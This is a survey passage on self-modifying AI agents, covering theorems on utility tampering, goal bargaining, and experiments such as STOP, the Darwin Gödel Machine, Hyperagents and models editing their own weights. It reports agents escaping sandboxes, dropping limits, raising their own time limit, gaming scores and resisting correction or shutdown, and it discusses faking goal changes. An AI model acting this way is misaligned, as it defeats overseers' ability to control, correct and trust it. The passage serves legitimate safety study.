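The hedonistic agent switches because it will be easier to satisfy afterwards. The ignorant agent expects to go on teaching as before, so it sees no difference between the options and may switch by accident. The class will then get the 0.1 that the agent failed to foresee.

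Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can act optimally by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version it actually becomes will also act optimally, as judged by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

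Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its value function is defined as the performance they want. Their theorem strengthens an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who showed that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy is safe in their sense, even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options. A designer who does not know which optimal policy the agent will follow needs this stronger result.

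It does not cover tampering with the inputs to the function. In another of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. A realistic agent would leave the function alone, because resetting it would make its future self play worse chess. But it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. EURISKO's rule H59 did something similar when it added its name to other rules' discoveries.

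The theorem is also difficult to apply to a trained model. Everitt and colleagues could specify how their agents valued the future, but a language model's weights contain no labelled utility function for an engineer to inspect. The model might behave like a realistic agent in some situations and like an ignorant one in others.

### Small errors in choosing

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent's choices are only nearly the best. They allowed it an error of ε, meaning that its expected total utility, judged from the start, is at most ε below the best it could achieve.

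The trouble comes from discounting. In the model, an agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, but it multiplies utility that arrives n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1. A loss of L that begins n steps ahead therefore counts as only γⁿL at the start. The agent can accept this loss and stay within its permitted error if

γⁿL ≤ ε, or equivalently L ≤ ε/γⁿ

The permitted loss grows exponentially with n until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have earned from that point on.

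For example, if γ is 0.99, the agent's total utility is at most 100. Suppose ε is 0.1, one thousandth of that maximum. After 100 steps, the modified agent may lose up to 0.27 of the utility then available, and after 500 steps about 15. By step 688 it may lose all 100. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate much sooner. If γ is 0.9 and ε is again one thousandth of the maximum, the agent can lose everything after 66 steps.

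Tětek and colleagues constructed a chain of versions to show that the bound is nearly exact. Each version acts perfectly and hands over to the next, until the chain reaches versions that do the wrong thing at every step. The total loss, as the first version values it, is at most ε.

They found no such growth for other kinds of imperfection. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or too strong a preference for early rewards. Each flaw causes some loss, but if the agent otherwise chooses perfectly, the worst possible loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Such an agent makes only changes that look good by its own standards, and those standards stay nearly right.

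These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every agent with small errors will deteriorate this way. The loss in the discounted total never exceeds ε, so someone who cares only about that total need not worry. But designers often use discounting to make the calculation manageable, even though they care about the distant future.

The comparison with an agent that cannot modify itself assumes that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step. A fixed program written to misbehave from step 688 onwards would do just as badly as the chain. Self-modification adds the risk that a planner that chooses well will replace itself with one that doesn't, because the damage is too far in the future to affect its choice.

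Tětek and colleagues did not model a person who could correct the agent, but their formula can be used to estimate how much one might help. If somebody restored the agent to within ε of the best choice every 100 steps, the permitted loss in the first example would never rise above about 0.27 on average. That person would have to measure the agent's performance without discounting the future as the agent does.

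### When others can see the goal

The models of Everitt and Tětek share an assumption that rules out one good reason for changing a goal. They assume that nothing outside the agent responds to the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider what happens when other agents do respond, a possibility that Omohundro had mentioned. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like a person's.)

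An earlier preprint of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, includes a simple game in which an AGI promises to reward a person called Alice if she helps it. Suppose the AGI cares only about paper clips. Alice's help is worth 10 clips to it, and rewarding her would use up 4. Once she has helped, the AGI will have 6 clips if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't. Alice foresees that it will break the promise, so she refuses to help, and the AGI gets nothing.

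The AGI could instead visibly change its utility function so that it loses more than 4 clips' worth of utility if it breaks a promise. Alice will then help, and the AGI will end up with 6 clips, which is better than nothing by its original function. A realistic agent that took Alice's reaction into account would therefore change its goal, for the same reason it kept its goal in the algebra example.

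Miller and colleagues argue that keeping a promise while leaving its utility function alone will not work for an agent if others base their decisions on the function itself. In their most extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. They conclude that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, cares how others will treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goal to influence how others treat it.

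The argument is persuasive when others can see the agent's goal but little else about the agent. If Alice could read the whole program, a fixed instruction to pay her might be enough. Programs that can prove facts about each other's code can keep their original goals and still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

An agent would usually do better still by only appearing to change its utility function. It might hide code that restored the old one later. Other agents would look for such tricks, so an agent that needed their trust would have a reason to make its goals easier to inspect. In the published paper's opening story, programmers discover that their paper-clip maker has made itself about as intelligent as a person, and they consider turning it off. It responds by giving their wishes half the weight in its utility function, because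 it calculates that they would probably catch it if it only pretended. People who can switch an agent off may therefore be able to give it a reason to adopt their aims, if they can tell a real change from a fake one.

A series of such bargains can reverse an AGI's original goal. In another of their examples, one AGI wants paper clips and another wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance and change their functions to value both equally. A third AGI then threatens war unless they agree to love thumbtacks and hate paper clips. They accept because, under their shared function, the thumbtacks they would gain from peace outweigh the loss of every paper clip. Each change was sensible under the function the AGI had at the time, but the AGI that originally wanted paper clips now works against them.

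It could have prevented this by making its second function rule out any later change that scored badly under the first. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it and might not have joined the alliance.

### The objective as written

The theorems about perfect agents protect the utility function that the agent starts with, but they don't help if that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial function and assume that it captures what people want. Schmidhuber's machine can replace its function only if it first proves that the replacement is better according to the present one.

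If the teacher's formula counts only correct answers, a Gödel machine might be able to prove that dropping the explanations would raise its score. A realistic agent would make the same change, and neither case would contradict any theorem about these agents.

Tětek and colleagues give a limit on the harm from a wrong function. If the function is never wrong by more than ε at any step, an agent that chooses perfectly loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.01, the agent therefore loses at most 2% of the maximum, but once the error reaches 0.5, the limit equals the maximum and there is no guarantee. The teacher's omission could easily cause an error that large, because a lesson without explanations might score 1 by her formula and be worth almost nothing to her.

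If she notices the mistake, the agent may resist her attempt to correct it. Suppose it expects a score of 0.9 under the present formula. With a corrected formula, it would spend time on explanations and score only 0.7 under the present one. A realistic agent would therefore keep the mistaken formula. Everitt and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They add that an agent designed to learn its utility function might rewrite itself to stop learning.

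The bargaining argument gives the teacher some leverage. If she will otherwise switch the agent off, and the agent expects to score zero after that, it should prefer a score of 0.7 and accept the correction. But by the present formula, it would score even higher if it could deceive her or disable the switch.

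## Agents that rewrite the program around a language model, 2023 to 2026

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it. Since 2023 researchers have built agents that skip the proof. A language model writes new code for its own scaffold, the new version attempts some tasks, and its score on them influences what happens to it. The model's weights stay the same.

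### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself code, they could give it its own code to improve.

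They needed a way to score improvers too, and used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Here s is a first attempt at a task, u is the function that scores attempts, L is the language model, and I(u, s, L) is the new attempt that the improver I returns. Each round applies the current improver to itself, with û as the scoring function:

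I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L), then I₂ = I₁(û, I₁, L), and so on.

The improver prompted the model for a creative solution whose main improvement was "novel and non-trivial". The prompt contained no instruction for the model to improve itself. The model received the same request for a puzzle as for the improver's own code, except for the description of the score. A person made the exercise self-improvement by choosing the improver's own code as the input.

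Zelikman and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, but the positions are secret and some of the labels are wrong. A solution must predict the correct labels of new strings. Across five runs, the average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One of the better improvers, from a fourth round, then beat the original on five other problems without further changes. The score rose from 21.2% with the original to 75.1% on finding values that satisfy a random logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations.

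With GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse on average, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. When most of the model's proposed changes made a program worse, an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could score best. Such an improver returns itself when applied to itself, so every later round produces the same program.

No outside check prevented this. The scoring function and the model were fixed, but the code that picked a winner was part of the improver, so each version chose its own replacement. The scoring function also had faults. An early version gave one program an accuracy of over 1,000% because the program returned its predictions in a form that Zelikman and colleagues had not expected.

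STOP is now mainly of historical interest. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe its scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand, though GPT-4 proposed search methods that researchers first published after its training cutoff. In later systems, a single program both solves the tasks and edits the code. One of them, Gödel Agent, replaces parts of its own code while running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field.

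### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad version could spoil everything after it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept a whole population instead, on the theory that an agent with a poor score may still have excellent descendants. Their system is an archive of coding agents and a fixed program that runs this loop:

1. The archive starts with one agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
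2. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
3. A language model reads the logs of the parent's work and proposes one new feature.
4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent. The old version stays in the archive.
5. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and, if it shows basic competence, 50 more. The strongest agents may get a longer test.
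6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the program stores it with its score. Otherwise the program discards it. The loop then returns to step 2.

This acceptance test is unusually lenient, because a new agent can pass even if it scores lower than its parent. The program later uses the scores to pick parents, and people use them to pick the best agent at the end.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, includes the instruction for proposing a feature. The model is told to write one detailed plan "that would improve the agent's coding ability" and help with any repository, not just one. It writes the plan as a feature request, like those programmers send each other. The parent receives the request as a normal programming job in its own repository. People therefore chose the target and the kind of improvement, and left the improvement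 itself to the model.

*Hyperagents* also gives a formula for a very similar way of choosing parents. Each agent gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent has. The chance of picking an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose that agent A scores 0.5 and has four children, B scores 0.4 and has none, and C scores 0.3 and has one. Their weights are about 0.146, 0.500 and 0.134, so the program picks B 64% of the time, A 19% and C 17%. It will probably try building on B before it gives A a fifth child.

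Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. On SWE-bench, where the tasks are changes to existing Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat too high, because it comes from tasks that guided the search, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

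The changes were sensible and rather ordinary. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing an exact passage, where the original agent could only view or replace the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at each task and have a model choose the best one. They wrote this routine into their scaffolds, so their descendants inherited it.

Better evidence of a real gain comes from tests that played no part in the search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in the best SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the original scaffold with the same model. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against the original's 14.2%. The agent that had developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original's 20.0%.

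Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the edits, the agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at editing agents. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The full system beat both reduced versions on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent descended from agents at rounds 4 and 56 that scored below their parents and that a rule accepting only improvements would have discarded.

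Lenat had to protect the part of EURISKO that kept the score, and the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise cannot edit its archive or the rule for picking parents. Even so, in a side experiment, one of its agents earned a high score without fixing the fault that the score was meant to detect. Stored scores can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested archives of this kind and found that, in 22 of 48 runs, selection based on old scores kept choosing the same unsafe programs after the permission rules changed.

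### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at improving itself because its tasks and its self-editing both involved programming. An agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at editing its own code. People had written the prompt for choosing what to improve, and the machine couldn't change it. *Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026, removes both restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups *Hyperagents* with Gödel Agent because both can edit the procedure that makes the changes.

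A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The archive and the loop are much as before, except that the parent's meta agent now decides what to change.

The original meta agent receives only the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. It can also look up past results and the number of rounds left, but nobody tells it to make anything better. The experimenters' goal affects it only through those results and through the choice of parents, which favours high scores. If the teacher ran her mathematics agent this way, the scoring would have to cover everything she cared about.

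The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the model, but not the model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments it also could not change how the system picks parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation.

On Polyglot, hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although nobody had designed their procedure for programming. Zhang and colleagues then tried two other jobs. In one, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Each system had five runs of 100 rounds. The median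 scores on new tasks were:

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent can get about half the papers right by accepting almost everything, as one version did when it accepted 99% of them and had an accuracy of 49%. A median of zero over five runs means that at least three runs ended with an agent that got every paper wrong, which is hard to do without a format error. The paper-review scores therefore mostly show which systems usually solved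 the format problem. The improvement in judging papers was probably closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71.

The robot scores are more informative. The median was 0.372 when the meta agent could change and 0.213 when the original meta agent made every edit, a difference Zhang and colleagues found statistically significant. They found no significant difference between hyperagents and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand. The practical benefit of hyperagents on these tasks was that nobody had to adapt them by hand.

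Much of what the meta agents built was for their own later use, including code to record scores across generations and a file for storing conclusions. In one run, the meta agent noted that generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that generation 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of papers and reaching only 52% accuracy. It attributed the change to an earlier correction that had gone too far and added explicit rejection criteria to the next prompt. Unlike the prohibitions that EURISKO wrote after its failed edit, these notes also included suggestions for what to try next.

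Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general by giving them an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it make new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent. The median gain was zero for both the original meta agent and those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents that had worked on papers and robots gained 0.630. Moving only their meta agents to the new job gave 0.620, while moving only their task agents gave 0.100. The procedure for making changes had carried over, and recursive self-improvement requires that procedure to improve.

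This advantage seems to be mainly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The starting agents had again scored zero because of the format, which makes the early gains look larger. Another test avoided this problem by starting with a good grader written by people, and the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

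Zhang and colleagues also let some hyperagents rewrite the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. The average score over the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule, but none of these differences was significant. The agents repeatedly reinvented a standard formula that gives extra weight to options that have rarely been tried.

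Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. The frozen model is another likely cause, since a scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-improvement that speeds up or continues without limit.

### Changes that nobody ordered

In STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, people asked a model to change its own code. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent given some other task would change itself. But the model chose the particular edits, and some of them broke limits that people had set.

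Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the model and the scoring function. At first they wrote these limits into the improver's text, but later versions of the improver often left them out, supposedly to simplify the code. When nothing enforced the limits, most of the early programs stayed within them, but the programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those.

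They also ran the generated code in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, and asked GPT-4 for 10,000 separate improvements. A simple text check found that the model had tried to run code outside the sandbox in 0.42% of them. With a warning not to change the sandbox setting, the rate was 0.46%, which was not a significant difference. The model's comments described such changes as efficiency measures.

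A rate of 0.42% is low for one proposal, but a search makes many, and the chance that at least one of 165 independent proposals avoids the sandbox is above one half. If avoiding it raises the score, selection will tend to keep that version, as it kept H59 in EURISKO.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system for automating machine-learning research, which is closer to the case of an agent given a job other than improving itself. People gave it a small working experiment and one or two example ideas, and it had to think of about 50 more, test them by editing the experiment's code, and write papers on the results. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that the system raised its own time limit from two hours to four and relaunched itself. Nobody had asked it to change the conditions under which it ran experiments.

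Raising the time limit counts as self-modification because the limit was part of the program around the model and the change affected later runs. But the change did not make the system more capable. Editing one number takes seconds and doubles the time available, so the incident supports Omohundro's argument only in the easiest case, where a change takes almost no effort and obviously helps.

The AI Scientist may have loosened its own limits without much reasoning about goals. Programmers often raise a limit when a job runs out of time, and a model that has learned from their code may do the same. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the system failed to carry out five of its 12 ideas because of programming errors and often cycled through faulty versions of the same code, which gives some reason to doubt that it planned very far ahead. But if habit alone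 can lead an agent to loosen its own limits, developers cannot rely on its lack of foresight to prevent this.

Dharna and colleagues collected incidents that surprised researchers who were working on something else. Nobody had staged the AI Scientist's edit, which makes it more convincing than a test built to provoke such behaviour. But people remember and report surprising incidents, so a collection of them doesn't show how often this happens. STOP's sandbox test gives a rate, but the model in that test had been asked to rewrite the code.

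The memory files in Hyperagents are a different kind of unrequested change. Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody asked for them, and suggest that capable systems with permission to edit their own code may develop such tools spontaneously. They may be right, but the meta agent had already been told to modify its code, and seeing the past results and the number of rounds left gave it reason to plan ahead. It chose a useful way to carry out a self-modification that people had ordered, which doesn't show that it would have started changing itself if it had only been told to review papers.

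An agent's user and its designers sometimes give it different orders. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes Live-SWE-agent, which adds to its own tools while it repairs somebody else's software. The user asks only for the repair, but the designers built the agent to change itself in this way.

Researchers could directly test whether an agent changes itself without being told to. They would give it a long job and permission to edit its own scaffold, without mentioning the scaffold in the instruction, then vary the length of the job and how much an edit would help. If the agent edits itself mainly when the edit saves more work than it takes, that would support Omohundro's account. Habit is the better explanation if the agent edits itself just as often when the edit cannot help.

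| System | Instruction | What it could edit | What stayed fixed | Acceptance test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | Return an improved solution with a novel main change | The improver's code, including how it picks a winner | The model and the scoring function | The current improver picks its own replacement by score | With GPT-4, average scores rose over one to three rounds; with GPT-3.5, they fell |
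| The AI Scientist (2024) | Think of research ideas, test them and write papers | The code of the experiment | The model | An automated reviewer scored the papers but did not check the code | It raised its own time limit from two hours to four |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Plan one general improvement to the agent's coding ability, then add it | The agent's tools and way of working | The model, the tasks, the planning prompt, the archive and the choice of parents | A new agent must run and still be able to edit code; a high score makes it a likelier parent | SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and Polyglot from 14.2% to 30.7% |
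| Hyperagents (2026) | Modify any part of the code | The task agent and the meta agent that makes the changes | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | A new agent must run; a high score makes it a likelier parent | Paper review rose from 0 to 0.710, and robot training from 0.060 to 0.372; the editing procedure also helped with a new job |

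## Models that change their own weights or train their successors, 2025 and 2026

Language models can also help change their own weights. They had trained on their own correct answers since at least 2022, but people designed the training procedure. In 2025 and 2026, researchers let models write more of that procedure, and then let them choose new weights directly.

### A model that writes its own lessons

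Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models) in June 2025. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which consists of study notes that restate the passage or draw conclusions from it. A passage about a historic city might yield separate notes on the city's location, age and cultural role. The model may also choose some training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. A training program then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the notes. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. The system discards notes that did not help and trains the model on those that did, so that it learns to write better ones.

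In one test, the model initially answered about 33% of the questions correctly, and training it on the passages themselves barely raised the score. According to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025), SEAL did better with its own notes than with material from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it succeeded 72.5% of the time on a task with few worked examples. But as the updates accumulated, new lessons overwrote old ones, and performance on earlier tasks fell considerably. If the teacher's agent worked this way, a week of training on geometry might make it worse at algebra.

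In SEAL, the model changes its weights only indirectly. It writes notes, and gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how much to change each weight. In the test with passages, the model was told to write down what followed from the text. People had built the loop that used its answer to update the weights.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post describing a model that itself chose new weights for another model. They called the method weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language and without gradient descent.

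Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. Astra could run Python code on the weights and read the small model's answers to practice problems. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the small model kept repeating pieces of its reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, or fragments of words. Astra traced the repetition to a single pattern in two layers of the network and removed it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model's score on a standard test of following instructions also rose, from 21% to 62.3%.

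The edit probably did not teach the small model any mathematics. Takehi and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeats itself, and got no significant improvement. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single fault that a local edit could remove.

It is less clear how much Astra understood. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. One of Astra's two published edits to the small model only set 256 columns of one matrix to zero. *Self-WSP* retested that edit and measured 13.8% on MATH-500, while the best of 352 random edits reached 14.0%. Astra's stronger edit, described above, scored 49.5% in the same tests, which luck is unlikely to explain.

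### A model that edits itself

In a paper dated 19 November 2026, Fan and colleagues gave a model this kind of access to its own weights. The paper opens with a passage from Turing's 1947 lecture about machines that alter their own instructions.

Their instruction resembles the teacher's but is much more specific. They tell the model that the weights it is about to edit are its own, ask it to become better at competition mathematics by changing them directly, and add that nothing will train it. They also suggest a method. The model should first look at its wrong and unfinished answers, then find the parts of the network behind the failure and check that changing those parts changes the behaviour. It should keep an edit only if it helps on problems that were not used to choose the edit. If no edit clearly reduces the failure without a significant loss of accuracy, the model should submit none.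 Because the model is told to change its weights, this experiment, like those with scaffolds, doesn't show what a model with some other job would do.

In each turn, the model can run some code or ask to run the network. It is limited to 200 code runs and 20 forward passes in total. (A forward pass usually means running a network once over a text, but here one pass can cover up to 512 answers.) The model may not do any training, and the Python session blocks any code that computes gradients or starts an optimiser, the program that would use them to adjust the weights.

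The model can spend a pass on a paired test, in which its original and edited versions answer the same practice problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that set their chance choices. For each problem, d is the share of answers that are right with the edit minus the share that are right without it. The result of a test on m problems is the average

δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)/m

together with an estimate of how far chance may have moved it. If the edited version gets two of three answers right on a problem and the original gets one, d for that problem is 1/3. Pairing ensures that neither version gets easier problems, but it does not remove all the noise, because even two runs with the same weights and seeds drift apart.

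### One edit, step by step

The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, reached one of its edits as follows:

1. It began with its own answers to 256 practice problems, under a limit of 4,096 tokens each. It had run out of tokens on 80.5% of them, but 96% of the answers it had finished were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it was slow to reach a conclusion.
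2. It read its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It compared answers that had finished with answers that had not. The two differed most in the late layers, so it edited layers 56 and 48 of its 64. Most tests of these edits showed harm, and it dropped them.
3. It guessed that the habit might start earlier and turned to layer 8. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, took the difference between the averages, and scaled it to length one. The result is a direction, u.
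4. It replaced each of the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output, W, with W − 0.05uuᵀW. This removes 5% of whatever the layer writes along u and leaves the rest alone.
5. It ran paired tests on 20, 30 and 39 problems. The edited version did better in all three, by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. That used up its passes, and it submitted the edit.

To illustrate step 4, suppose a hidden state had only two entries, u were (0.6, 0.8), and the layer wrote (10, 5). The component of (10, 5) along u has length 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The edit removes 5% of this component, which is 0.05 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), so the layer writes (9.7, 4.6) instead.

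Fan and colleagues then gave both versions 490 new problems, eight times each, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% without the edit to 58.3% with it. The gain just passed the significance test they had fixed in advance (p = 0.038), but it is small. 289 answers were right only with the edit, and 247 only without it.

People supplied much of this edit. The Python session came with four helper functions, which find a layer's output matrices, scale a direction to length one, take the difference between two group averages, and compute W − αuuᵀW, and the edit consists of little more than these steps. Samuel would have said that the machine had been instructed how to proceed, though nobody told it which layer to choose, which answers to compare or how much to remove.

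### Four sizes of the same model

Fan and colleagues gave the same order and tools to four sizes of Qwen3.5, which they name by billions of weights.

| Model | Token limit per answer | Paired tests | Decision | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,384 | 0 | Made no edit | Unchanged |
| 4B | 16,384 | 17 | Withdrew its edits | Unchanged |
| 9B | 16,384 | 18 | Submitted an edit | 47.5% to 0.0% |
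| 27B, first session | 16,384 | 5 | Withdrew its edit | Unchanged |
| 27B, second session | 4,096 | 15 | Submitted an edit | 57.2% to 58.3% |

The 2B model said it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit. It had the access and the instruction, but did not treat its own structure as something it could work on. In any case, nine in ten of its code runs failed.

The 4B model did change its own weights, but by guesswork. In all 17 of its tests, the edited version solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. The model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 of the network's weight arrays, and undid them all only at the end.

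The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show a loss of accuracy. The model concluded that its changes had made things worse or done nothing, and then submitted them. On every new problem, the edited version produced garbled text until it ran out of tokens.

Fan and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. No model improved itself at the token limit that all four sizes shared. The 27B model succeeded only after a lower limit made its tests quicker, and the researchers didn't try that limit with the smaller models. Size clearly helped the 27B model act on its own test results, but one complete session for each smaller model can't show at what size the ability begins.

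A separate experiment is better evidence that the 27B model can find a fault by looking for it. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one, found a ratio of 1,397 in layer 30 and at most about 162 in the other matrices it measured, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the layer-30 matrix would have brought it to 55.0%, so the other changes did harm. The repair also carried over to problems with images, which the model had never used in the session. This fault was easy to see because one matrix stood out so far from the rest. Even so, the 9B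 model printed a similar statistic for its own damaged copy, in which the bad matrix stood out eightfold, and did not remark on it.

### Eight more sessions

The 27B model did better under a second set of rules. Fan and colleagues let it test up to four edits side by side and asked it to test the parts of an edit separately. They also set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read. When the model was ready to submit an edit, their program tested it once on 256 of these problems, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw it.

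In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The original scored 57.2% on the new problems. The edit from session 1 scored 57.8%, which is not significantly better, while the edits from sessions 2 and 8 scored 61.3% and 63.8%. In session 8, the model added 0.5 to one setting in each of its 48 linear-attention layers, using none of the four helper functions. These layers store earlier text in a fixed-size memory. According to the model, the change made them forget faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

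Fan and colleagues say the model in use kept improving over these sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. But every session began from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. The check compared each new edit with the original model, not with the version in use. If the same three edits had come in the opposite order, the second and third would each have replaced a better one. Three different results would come in rising order one time in six by chance.

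The check also poorly predicted how much an edit would help. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, but 0.5 and 6.6 points, respectively, on the new problems. The check may still have helped to filter out edits that did nothing, since the model withdrew two after it showed a gain of only 0.2 points. All these figures come from one group's runs on one family of models.

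### Ways of raising the score that did not count

Under the grading rule, an answer that ran out of tokens received no credit, even if the model had already worked out the result. In one such answer, the model stated the result, said it would write it out, and repeated this until it reached the limit. The quickest way to raise the score might have been an edit that made the model stop thinking after a fixed time, whatever the problem. This would have ended the repetition in stuck answers, but it would also have cut short answers that needed more work. Fan and colleagues forbade such edits because they wanted the model to repair the cause of the failure.

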